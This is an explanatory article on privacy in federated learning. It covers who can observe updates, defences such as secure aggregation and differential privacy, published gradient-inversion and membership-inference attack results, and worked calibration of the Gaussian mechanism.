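# Privacy defences in deployed federated learning: how often differential privacy is used, and how the Gaussian mechanism works in practice

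## How does federated learning work, and who can see what?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without copying the data to one place. The parties, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or individual phones. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the change in the model's parameters, called its update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train language and image models on what people type and photograph, which is often too private or too bulky to upload. Hospitals have adopted the method because privacy law and institutional rules often stop them from pooling patient records.

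The raw data stay where they are, but every update is computed from those data and can reveal information about them, so a federation can add further defences. Some use cryptography or special hardware to hide individual updates. Differential privacy instead adds random noise, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result. The protection each defence gives depends on who is observing and at which point in training.

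### One round with three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 patient records, all with the same columns, and want a model that predicts readmission from two measurements. The model has two parameters, and their current shared values are (0.50, 0.20). A real neural network may have millions of parameters, but the arithmetic is the same.

The server sends the parameters (0.50, 0.20) to all three hospitals. Each hospital runs stochastic gradient descent on its own records. It takes a small batch, works out which direction to shift the parameters to reduce the prediction error on that batch, shifts them slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next batch. With five passes over the data and batches of 20, A makes 25 shifts, B makes 75 and C makes 150. The hospitals end up with different parameters because their patients differ.

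| Hospital | Records | Weight | Parameters after local training | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (0.90, 0.10) | (+0.40, −0.10) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (0.60, 0.30) | (+0.10, +0.10) |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | (0.40, 0.20) | (−0.10, 0.00) |

The server then takes an average in which each hospital counts in proportion to its records. If $n_k$ is the number of records at client $k$ and $n$ is the total, the rule is

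$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

For the first parameter this gives 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.51, and for the second 0.22. The server sends out (0.51, 0.22) and the next round begins. Returning only the update gives a hospital no more privacy than returning its new parameters, because the server knows the starting point and can calculate one from the other.

If each hospital took a single step on all its records, the result would equal one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. The extra local steps reduce communication. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, they cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Training still takes many rounds, typically 500 to 10,000 for a model trained on phones, and the server receives new updates in every round.

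### Hospitals and phones as clients

That estimate comes from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey that also established the terms for two kinds of federation. A cross-silo federation joins a few organisations, typically 2 to 100. A cross-device federation joins phones or other personal devices, in principle up to ten billion, and a small sample of them takes part in each round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model for Google's Gboard keyboard that trained on 6,500 phones a round for 3,000 rounds. Over 38 days, 8.5 million phones contributed.

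When federated learning runs on phones, the company behind the app operates the server, chooses the training program and ships the finished model. Each phone holds its own user's data, and the user can usually opt out but has no say in the design. In a hospital federation, the partners must agree on who runs the server. It could be one of the hospitals, a university or an outside firm. The data come from patients, who operate none of the machines and may not know that the federation exists.

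Protecting a client means something different for phones and hospitals. Hiding one phone's contribution hides one person, while hiding one hospital's contribution hides hundreds or thousands of patients at once. That is hard to do when only three hospitals contribute, so a hospital federation may aim to hide single patients or single records instead. Hospitals also normally contribute to every round, whereas no phone could have contributed to more than 8 of the first 5,000 rounds of an English keyboard model that Daly and colleagues trained on Google's older system.

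### What each observer sees

The server's operator sees the most, as does any cloud company with administrative access to the machine. In plain federated averaging, the operator holds every client's individual update in every round, along with every version of the shared model. Some updates expose a client's data almost directly. McMahan and colleagues noted in their original paper that if a simple text model represents a message by the words it contains, the non-zero entries of the update reveal exactly which words the user typed. Security researchers distinguish an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives, from a malicious one, which may also alter the protocol. Most of the cryptographic guarantees below are easier to obtain against an honest-but-curious server.

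Clients never receive each other's updates directly, but they receive the shared model. Hospital A knows its own contribution, so if it also knows the averaging weights, it can subtract 0.1 × (0.90, 0.10) from (0.51, 0.22) to get (0.42, 0.21), the combined contribution of B and C. In a federation of two hospitals, the same subtraction would expose the other hospital's parameters exactly. In a federation of three, any two that cooperate can isolate the third's.

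An outsider on the network sees all the traffic in both directions unless it is encrypted. Ordinary encryption hides everything except that messages pass and roughly how large they are.

Whoever receives the finished model may have its parameters or may only be able to query it. On phones, this group can include hundreds of millions of users, because a company may install the model on that many devices. Avent and colleagues point out that cross-silo federations often release the final model only to the participants, which shifts concern from outsiders towards the other clients. Engineers may also see intermediate models from several training runs.

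### What each defence hides, and from whom

| Defence | Server | Other clients | Outsider on the network | Recipient of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport encryption (scrambles messages in transit) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Secure aggregation (gives the server only the sum of the updates) | Sees the sum, not single updates | Not stopped: they still receive the shared model | Cannot read updates | Not stopped |
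| Homomorphic encryption (lets the server add up updates it cannot read) | Stopped, if it never holds the key | Not stopped | Cannot read updates | Not stopped |
| Trusted hardware (runs the server's program in sealed memory) | Sees only what the program releases | Stopped during training only if the hardware also keeps intermediate models from them | Cannot read encrypted uploads | Not stopped |
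| Sharing only part of the model | Sees the shared part | See the shared part | Sees the shared part, unless encrypted | Sees whatever the finished model contains |
| Differential privacy (adds calibrated noise) | Limited, if the noise goes in before the server can read the data | Limited | Limited, if clients add enough noise before sending | Limited |

Transport encryption, the kind web browsers use, does not protect an update once the server has decrypted it for averaging (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026, *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*).

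Secure aggregation closes that gap by adding masks that cancel when the updates are summed. For the first parameter, the three weighted updates are +0.04, +0.03 and −0.06, which add up to +0.01. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 5, then A sends 0.04 + 7 − 3 = 4.04, B sends 0.03 − 7 + 5 = −1.97, and C sends −0.06 + 3 − 5 = −2.06. Each number is useless alone, but the three still sum to 0.01. The protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) works this way, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number so that the masked values reveal nothing about the size of the original updates. Clients also share encrypted fragments of their secrets beforehand, because otherwise a single client dropping out would leave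 masks uncancelled and ruin the sum.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz et al., 2019) describes a production system that used an early version of secure aggregation. The server's workload grew with the square of the number of users, which limited each group to a few hundred, and the server could see each group's total when it added them together. Newer protocols handle thousands of clients per round. Hospital federations have the opposite problem of too few participants, since a sum over three contributors hides much less than a sum over three hundred.

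The guarantee also covers only a single round. According to *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021), a server that knows who took part in which round may be able to combine the sums from different rounds and reconstruct one client's model. Suppose all three hospitals contribute on Monday and only A and B on Tuesday. If A's and B's models have barely changed overnight, the difference between the totals is close to C's contribution. The paper proposes restricting which clients may appear together, so that the server can recover at most a sum over several of them. This problem does not arise in a hospital federation where every site joins every round.

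Homomorphic encryption achieves a similar result, but someone has to hold the decryption key. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a 2024 post from the US standards agency, describes the simplest solution as an extra participant who decrypts only totals and never colludes with the server. Such a participant is hard to find in many real settings. Another option is to split the key among the clients so that no party can decrypt alone. Giving every client a full copy of the key is simpler still, but the server then needs only one client's help to read everyone's updates.

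Trusted hardware replaces the cryptographic protocol with a processor that can prove which program it is running and that keeps its memory hidden even from the machine's owner. Clients must then trust the chip's manufacturer. In Google's older system, phones computed updates and sent them to the server. In its new one, Daly and colleagues report in a 2026 paper, phones upload encrypted training data, and all the training happens inside trusted hardware on the server. The operator can see which uploads go into each round but not what they contain, and the only readable output is what a publicly logged program releases. Avent and colleagues had argued strongly against sending raw examples to such hardware, because a breach would expose the examples themselves and not just gradients. Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage co-authored both papers. The new design lets outsiders check what the server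 does, which the older one did not, but the earlier objection still applies because, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge, current hardware has known weaknesses.

Sharing only part of the model is the least understood of these measures. A hospital might keep some layers to itself or, in a variant called split learning, run the first layers locally and send their output to the server, which runs the rest. Fewer numbers leave the hospital, but those that do can still reveal something about the patients. Avent and colleagues listed a formal privacy analysis of split learning as an open problem.

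Differential privacy is the only defence in the table that limits what the finished model reveals. Whether it also limits what the server sees depends on where the noise is added. If the server adds it after averaging, the server has already seen the updates without noise. If each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, the server sees only noisy updates, but the model is considerably less accurate. Alternatively, each client can add a small share of the noise and use secure aggregation, so that the server can read only the total.

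### Minimisation is not anonymisation

The last column of the table follows from the arithmetic. The three-hospital round produces the same new model, (0.51, 0.22), whether it runs with flawless secure aggregation or with no protection at all. Secure aggregation changes who can see the calculation but not its result, so whoever receives the finished model can do exactly the same things with it in either case. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) starts from this gap. The protocols provably prevent the server from learning anything beyond the sum, but the proofs don't cover how much the sum itself reveals about one user.

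In 2021, Bonawitz and colleagues at Google named the two concerns data minimisation and data anonymisation, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) restates them. Data minimisation means that each party should have access to as little data as possible during a computation, for as short a time as possible. Data anonymisation means that the released model should not vary significantly with the presence or absence of any one person's data. A system can have either without the other. If three hospitals use perfect cryptography to train a model that memorises a rare patient's record, they have minimised the data but not anonymised it. A data centre that pools every record and trains with differential privacy has anonymised the data without minimising it.

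Federated learning by itself provides data minimization but not anonymization. Daly and colleagues list "no formal anonymization" for 2017 to 2020 in their historical table, and they credit differential privacy with providing formal anonymization in later systems. NIST makes the same distinction, using the terms input privacy and output privacy, and its *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* treats a complete system as one that has both.

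The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, and says that controllers, the organisations responsible for the data under data-protection law, have to assess each case. It also says that in most cases reconstructing the original data from gradients may not be possible. In Britain, *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, asks organisations to consider an attacker who watches the gradients, follows the model over time, singles out one client's update or manipulates the model. If organisations find that the shared information could expose people, it advises them to add another privacy technology.

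## What can be recovered from an unprotected federation?

Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from a client's update. Membership inference tries only to determine whether the client trained on a person's record that the attacker already has. Published results for both attacks range from exact recovery to nothing useful, depending mostly on how many examples go into an update, how many steps the client takes before sending it, and whether the server has tampered with the model.

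### Why an update carries its training data

Consider one neuron in the first layer of a network. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on if it is positive. During training, the gradient for each weight equals an error signal (how much the loss changes with the neuron's output) multiplied by the measurement that came in through that weight. The gradient for the bias is the error signal alone, so dividing one by the other leaves the measurement:

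$$x = \frac{\partial L / \partial W}{\partial L / \partial b}$$

If a patient has a heart rate of 72 and a creatinine level of 1.4, and the error signal is −0.5, the weight gradients are −36 and −0.7 and the bias gradient is −0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives exactly 72 and 1.4.

Averaging over a batch makes this recovery fail. If the batch also includes a second patient with a heart rate of 50, a creatinine level of 0.8 and an error signal of +0.25, the same division gives a heart rate of 94 and a creatinine level of 2.0. Neither patient has those values, but they are plausible for a real patient. People can usually see errors in a reconstructed photograph, but not in a row of numbers. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, argue that this has contributed to the impression that tabular data are safer than images.

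Deeper networks rarely allow a direct division, so most attacks search instead. The attacker starts from random noise or a generic image, runs it through the model the client used, and compares the resulting gradient with the one the client sent. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer and repeats this thousands of times. If $g$ is the client's gradient over $B$ examples and $d$ is a measure of distance, the search is

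$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_B} \; d\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \nabla L(x_j, y_j),\; g\right)$$

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) traces this objective to 2019 work by Zhu and colleagues and notes that it has hardly changed since. Newer attacks mostly add outside knowledge, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar, or an image generator that was trained on faces and so produces only faces. Attackers often don't need to search for the labels $y_j$, because they can work them out from the last layer's gradient.

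Larger batches are harder to reconstruct from their gradients. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review with its own experiments, proves that when a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, a different batch can produce exactly the same gradient. In practice, attacks fail well before that limit. For scale, a batch of 64 colour images at 128 × 128 pixels holds about 3.1 million numbers. Local training also makes reconstruction harder, because a client that takes 50 steps sends the sum of 50 gradients, each computed at different parameter values, and the server knows only the client's starting and final parameters.

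### What an honest server can reconstruct

Du and colleagues measured the effect of local steps. They attacked groups of four or eight 32 × 32-pixel images, either by adjusting pixels or by steering an image generator. They scored the results with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

| Images in the update | Attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
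|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adjusting pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 4 | Steering a generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| 8 | Adjusting pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| 8 | Steering a generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

By that threshold, every attack had failed by the fourth step, whereas the hospital with 600 records in the earlier example took 150 steps a round. Even with a single step, reconstruction quality dropped once images exceeded roughly 64 × 64 pixels or batches exceeded about 30 images. Reconstructions also lost the details that matter most for privacy. For example, a reconstructed image of a clock kept the outline but not the time.

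Two more recent attacks, *NL-SME* (2025) and *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026), address the multi-step problem by estimating gradients at intermediate parameter values to approximate the hidden steps. *NL-SME* averages the gradients at a symmetric pair of points. Ghosh and Bhattacharya average over several points along a curved path from the starting parameters to the final ones. Their reconstructions were more faithful than those of the strongest earlier attack of this type, but their test images were only about 30 pixels across. Nobody has proved that the number of steps at which today's attacks fail will also stop later ones.

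At realistic image sizes the attacks do much worse. Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker almost every advantage, with one image, one local step and known labels. At 224 × 224 pixels they attacked five modern image classifiers and recovered recognisable structure from only one, Swin-T. From its successor, SwinV2-T, they got faint traces of overall colour. Two versions of the same older network differ only in the order of operations inside each block, yet one leaked and the other did not. The attack also failed on three object-detection models when the clients trained them in the normal way.

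Five of the seven researchers behind that study work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated-learning company. The team deliberately excluded attackers with learned knowledge of what the images look like, and acknowledges that earlier work reconstructed 224 × 224 images using a pretrained network. Their conclusion that inversion is improbable in modern systems therefore applies only to image data, with an honest server and an attacker who has no such help.

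The most recent attack, from November 2026, targets low-rank fine-tuning, in which clients train only small matrices added to a large pretrained model. Because clients send fewer parameters, the attacker has less information, and the patches of reconstructed images tend to be jumbled. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) solved this by having the server add trainable parameters that encode each patch's position. With one image and one step, the reconstruction error fell roughly tenfold on 32 × 32 images and roughly sixfold on 128 × 128 faces. They class this server as honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol and the additions do not harm the model. That is a loose use of "honest", since the server has chosen a design that leaks more.

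### Medical images and typed text

Medical images follow the same pattern. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, simulated a federation that trained a chest X-ray classifier. Eight clients held between 8 and 512 images each, used batches of four or eight, and made one pass through their data each round. A ninth client trained on one image for one step. The attack started from an average chest X-ray and got closer to the patient's image only for the ninth client. Retinal photographs gave the same result. For the other eight clients, attacks late in training produced convincing X-rays that matched no patient in the training set.

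The same experiments cast doubt on Du and colleagues' conclusion that inversion works only early in training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from a pretrained model and got sharper reconstructions near the end, so the stage of training isn't a reliable defence.

A newer test, on brain scans, recovered even less. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated federation that trains a model to turn MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. With one slice per update, the attack recovered only coarse anatomy. Similarity to the original never exceeded 0.16, where 1 means identical.

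Text is more exposed, partly because words come from a fixed list. *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, by Suliman, Leith and Halimi, studied the next-word model in Google's Gboard keyboard, which ends with one output and one bias for each of 9,502 dictionary words. For each prediction, the gradient on a word's bias is the probability the model gave that word, minus one if the user typed it. Only the typed word's gradient can be negative, so the signs of the gradients reveal which words the user typed.

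Suliman and colleagues tested this with an honest server and simulated clients, each of which trained on 64 sentences from Stack Exchange in batches of 32. They applied the attack to the sum of many clients' updates, which is all the server would receive under secure aggregation. When the final layer had biases, adding more clients to the sum appeared to give no extra protection. Without biases, the attack became less effective as the number of clients grew. The sum does not reveal which client typed a given word, but a rare name or an address can identify someone on its own.

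### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can set up the model so that batch averaging no longer hides individual records. Diana and colleagues did this for tabular data by changing the network's parameter values but not its architecture. They gave every neuron in the first layer the same weights, so that each record gets a single score, and a different bias, which acts as a threshold on that score. Suppose one neuron responds to all records scoring above 0.4 and another to those above 0.7. After rescaling, subtracting their gradients leaves only the contribution of records scoring between 0.4 and 0.7. If there is just one such record, the division from the heart-rate example recovers it exactly.

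The server can't see how many records fall into a slice, so in the next round it divides the slice further with extra thresholds. It then uses an algebraic check to determine whether it has separated every record in the slice, and concentrates on the slices where it hasn't. Against a client with 2,048 records from US census data, the attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds and had confirmed them all by round 12. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, and partway through it mixed real records with false ones that the attacker could not tell apart. The client in this experiment trained a small, fully connected network and took one step per round on its whole dataset, which made it an easier target than a client that trains for several passes.

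Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, applied a related idea to clinical text. Their malicious server added a module to the language model, just after the layer that turns words into numbers, to sort the words into separate bins. Six simulated clients trained on public radiology reports and discharge summaries, cut into sequences of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The server recovered between 27% and 75% of the sequences exactly. For discharge summaries, the rate fell from about 65–70% with batches of 64 sequences to about 28% with batches of 256. The choice of tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, made no significant difference.

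The module added about 193,000 parameters to a model of 13.4 million, so any client that counted parameters would have noticed. Parampottupadam and colleagues point out that current production frameworks do not require clients to check. They also describe their figures as an upper bound, since the clients in the experiment used no defences.

### Membership inference

When Raggio and colleagues used inversion to reconstruct training images from one federation, they could recover little more than the outline of a head. The same federation was very vulnerable to membership inference, a simpler attack that only tries to determine whether a particular image was used in training.

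Four hospitals with 79 patients between them trained the MRI-to-CT model for 20 rounds, with one pass through their data per round and batches of eight slices. For each candidate scan, the server computed the scan's gradient on the current shared model and measured how closely its direction matched that of each hospital's update. If a scan fits hospital A's update much better than the others', A probably trained on it. To turn this into a probability, the server fitted a normal distribution to the other hospitals' scores and found where A's score fell within it.

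The attack's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a scan from the training set above one that was not in it, so 0.5 means guessing. Secure aggregation, which hides each hospital's update from the server, lowered the AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56. Raggio and colleagues call that near-random, but 0.23 is below chance, and an attacker who knew to reverse the ranking would score 0.77. With so few patients, the 0.23 may be noise.

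The result is an upper bound because this attacker already had the patient's MRI and CT scans. Someone with those scans usually knows a lot about the patient. The attack would also reveal that the patient was treated at a particular hospital or took part in a particular study. If every participant in a study has the same illness, knowing that the patient took part reveals their diagnosis.

### Leaks through the finished model

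Nearly all of these attacks need individual updates, but people who never observed the training can still attack the finished model. An overfitted model makes smaller errors on examples it trained on than on new ones, so an attacker who can query it can test whether a particular example was in the training set. Raggio and colleagues cite earlier evidence that federated models resist this no better than centrally trained ones. Attackers can also use optimisation to generate images from the finished parameters. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe these images as reflecting the training set in general, which makes them less specific than an image inverted from one client's gradient.

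Secure aggregation stopped the membership attack on updates in Raggio and colleagues' federation, but it would not stop an attack on the finished model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that a federation can add noise centrally to protect the finished model when encryption already hides the updates.

The other clients are somewhere in between. An attacking client could subtract its own share from the shared model, as in the three-hospital example, and apply the same inversion methods to the remainder. With many clients, the remainder mixes a lot of data together, but with only two hospitals, each can attack the other as effectively as the server could.

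### The dispute over realism

For five years, researchers who doubt the threat have argued that the attacks depend on strong assumptions. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that some attacks weaken substantially without them. Du and colleagues add that published attacks often target a client that puts all its data into one batch and takes one step, or a model with specially chosen starting weights. Clients in production normally take many steps and send only the total change. Du and colleagues also ranked attackers' assumptions from easily met ones, such as knowing the model, to active tampering, which they consider too strong an assumption because clients could easily detect it.

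Suliman and colleagues list what a phone user has to trust in federated learning: that the server follows the protocol, that nobody designed the model to leak, that the keys behind secure aggregation are genuine, that the other participants are real phones, and that the software does not bypass aggregation. They argue that if users can trust a company that far, it could collect the raw data, hold them in memory during training and then delete them, with about the same privacy.

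A 2023 study of traffic from a real Android phone found that Gboard sent logs of its federated-learning activity along with device identifiers, which would let the operator work out who had taken part in training. The operator also controlled which training group each phone joined. This was Google's older system. The newer one logs its programs publicly, which addresses part of the problem.

The two sides mostly address different questions. The sceptics have good evidence that an honest server learns little about images from ordinary local training. This evidence does not cover text, where the Gboard attack worked with an honest server, or membership inference, which succeeded despite ordinary local training. The dispute over malicious servers is about whether anyone would notice an attack. The radiology attack would be easy to detect, but only if someone looked. The attack on census records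 would be harder to detect, because it does not change the model's architecture and the attacker can choose realistic-looking parameter values.

### Which conditions hold in a hospital federation

Hospital projects often use small batches, but this matters less when each update combines many of them. A site with several hundred patients usually takes dozens or hundreds of training steps per round, which is probably the strongest protection for images in an undefended federation. Sites with only a handful of cases, as can happen with a rare disease, lack this protection, as do federations that send a gradient after every step. Because the protection is a side effect of how people train models, a change made to speed up training could remove it without anyone considering the effect on privacy.

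The risk of tampering depends on who runs the server and who checks the model. Hospital partners usually know one another, and healthcare projects typically assume that the clients trust each other and the server is honest but curious. If that assumption is wrong, a hospital is an easier target than a phone. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of participating organisations at 5 to 10 a round, so each hospital's update is combined with few others. Hospitals also tend to join every round, which would give a malicious server the 11 or 12 rounds that the census attack needed, whereas a phone joins only a few.

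A Swedish pilot had several of these weaknesses at once. Two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, which gradient inversion could expose to the other participant. The authority acknowledged that such an attack would not be trivial. The project was not extended, though Valadi and colleagues say Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning where organisations assess the risks properly. The pilot used tabular data, so the reassuring results on images do not show whether the authority was too cautious.

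The authority identified a risk but did not report a breach. The reconstruction and membership attacks above were all simulations, not documented breaches of deployed federations. This is weak evidence that no breach has happened, because clients cannot detect a server that only studies the updates it legitimately receives.

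## How does the Gaussian mechanism protect a federated model?

The attacks in the previous section work because an update, or the model built from it, depends measurably on particular people's data. Differential privacy limits that dependence, so the limit also holds against attacks not yet invented. Federations usually achieve it with the Gaussian mechanism, which caps the length of each contribution, sums the contributions and adds normally distributed noise to the total.

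### The definition

Consider a randomised procedure $M$ that takes a dataset and returns an output, such as a trained model. Two datasets are neighbours if one contains everything in the other plus the data of one more person. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours $x$ and $x'$ in either order, and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

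If δ is zero, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with a person's data as without it. For ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. If an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data, studying a model trained with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With ε = 5, the limit is 99.3%.

The δ allows for rare outputs whose probability ratio exceeds the limit set by ε. It must be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's full record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The examples below use δ = 10⁻⁵, which suits a dataset of thousands of people but not millions.

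The definition leaves open what "one person's data" means, and the protection it gives depends on this choice, called the unit of privacy. In a federation, neighbouring datasets may differ by one record, by all the records of one patient or phone user, or by one whole client. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) chose the user in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. One person may type thousands of words into a phone and may type the same secret several times, so hiding any single word would protect that person very little.

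Two properties make differential privacy practical for machine learning. The first is post-processing immunity, which means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is at least as private as the output (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024, *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*). A server can therefore average, round or fine-tune noisy results without weakening the guarantee. The second is composition, which means that when a procedure uses the same data repeatedly, the privacy losses add up predictably.

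How much noise a procedure needs depends on its sensitivity, the furthest that its noiseless result $f$ can move when one unit joins or leaves:

$$\Delta = \max_{x, x'} \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_2$$

Here the distance is the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance between two lists of numbers.

### One noisy round

Nothing naturally limits the length of an update. A client with unusual data might send a huge one, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The mechanism therefore begins by clipping. If an update $u_k$ is longer than a bound $C$, the client or the server shrinks it to length $C$ and keeps its direction:

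$$\bar{u}_k = u_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\right)$$

In the three-hospital example, the updates were (+0.40, −0.10), (+0.10, +0.10) and (−0.10, 0.00), with lengths 0.41, 0.14 and 0.10. With C = 0.2, only hospital A's update is too long, so clipping shrinks it to (+0.194, −0.049). To keep the arithmetic simple, the hospitals now count equally instead of in proportion to their records. The clipped updates add up to (+0.194, +0.051).

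Adding or removing any one hospital can now move this sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C. (Replacing one hospital's data with another's could move it by 2C, so a guarantee based on replacement needs twice the noise.) The server then draws a separate random number for each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $zC$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier, adds them to the sum and divides by the number of clients:

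$$\tilde{u} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bar{u}_k + \mathcal{N}(0,\, z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in a single round, the noise multiplier z must be about 3.73, so the standard deviation on each coordinate of the sum is 0.75. Suppose the two noise draws are +0.60 and −0.90. The noisy sum is (+0.794, −0.849) and the noisy average is (+0.265, −0.283), compared with an average of (+0.065, +0.017) without noise. The noisy average gives the server almost no information about which way to move the model, even though the model has only two parameters.

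The division needs care because the number of clients changes when one joins. McMahan and colleagues divide by the expected number of clients, weighted by how much data each may contribute, rather than the number who take part. This divisor is constant, so the sensitivity of the average is C divided by that constant. They also tried dividing by the actual total weight, with a minimum to stop it getting too small. This tracks the true average more closely, but their bound on the sensitivity is twice as large for the same minimum.

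A small clipping bound C distorts long updates, which biases the model against clients whose data differ from the rest, while a large C requires more noise. McMahan and colleagues tuned C by experiment. They also considered it natural to clip each layer of a neural network separately, since the layers' updates can differ greatly in length. With $m$ layers, a bound of $C/\sqrt{m}$ on each keeps the length of the whole update within C.

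### How much noise is enough?

The standard textbook rule for the noise multiplier is

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical rule gives a noise multiplier of about 4.84. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows that this rule adds more noise than necessary when ε is small. The rule's proof covers only ε below 1. The paper also proves that the required noise cannot keep falling in proportion to 1/ε as ε grows, so when ε is large enough, the rule adds too little noise to provide the stated privacy guarantee.

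To see where the excess comes from, consider an observer who sees one output and asks how many times likelier it was with the patient's data than without. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss, which is random because the output is. For the Gaussian mechanism, in the worst case where the patient's contribution has the full length C, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean $1/(2z^2)$ and variance $1/z^2$. At z = 3.73, the mean is 0.036 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so the observer learns very little from a typical output.

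The textbook proof requires the privacy loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ. That is sufficient but not necessary, because it treats every output with a loss above ε as a complete failure, even if the loss is only slightly above. Balle and Wang replaced it with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2z} - \varepsilon z\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{2z} - \varepsilon z\right) \le \delta$$

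Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. No formula gives z directly, but a computer can quickly find it by trying values. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, z is about 3.73. The loss then exceeds 1 in about 16 of every 100,000 outputs, more than the 1 in 100,000 that δ seems to allow, but the excesses are so small that the definition still holds. The textbook condition would require a z of about 4.38, and the textbook proof's approximation for the tail of the normal distribution raises that to 4.84.

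The exact calibration cuts the variance of the noise by about 41% here, and Balle and Wang report reductions of at least a third in their experiments. The privacy guarantee is the same, so a federation that uses the older rule loses accuracy without gaining privacy.

### Ten hospitals and ten thousand phones

The total noise does not depend on how many clients take part, because its job is to hide one client. The average divides the noise by the number of clients, so the more clients share it, the less it matters. It also grows with the size of the model, since every parameter gets its own random number. For $d$ parameters, the noise in the average has a length of about

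$$\frac{zC\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

The true average of the clipped updates has length at most C, and is usually shorter because the clients' updates point in different directions. With z = 3.73, the noise compares with that limit as follows.

| Clients in the round | Noise length, 1 million parameters | Noise length, 10,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 373C | 37C |
| 100 | 37C | 3.7C |
| 1,000 | 3.7C | 0.37C |
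| 10,000 | 0.37C | 0.04C |

For the same privacy guarantee, the signal can be nearly three times as long as the noise with 10,000 phones, but with ten hospitals the noise is at least 373 times as long as the signal. This difference is due simply to the number of clients.

The comparison slightly overstates the harm to training, because the noise spreads evenly over a million directions and only about 0.37C of it lies along the direction of the ten hospitals' average update. The rest pushes the model in random directions. The server could reduce the damage by taking much smaller steps or by shrinking the noisy average towards zero, which post-processing immunity allows. Balle and Wang show that, when the true values also follow a normal distribution, the best shrinking factor is the variance of the signal divided by the combined variance of signal and noise. If the true average has length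 C and spreads evenly over a million parameters, the factor is about 0.88 for 10,000 phones. For ten hospitals it is about 0.000007, so the best estimate of their update is practically zero.

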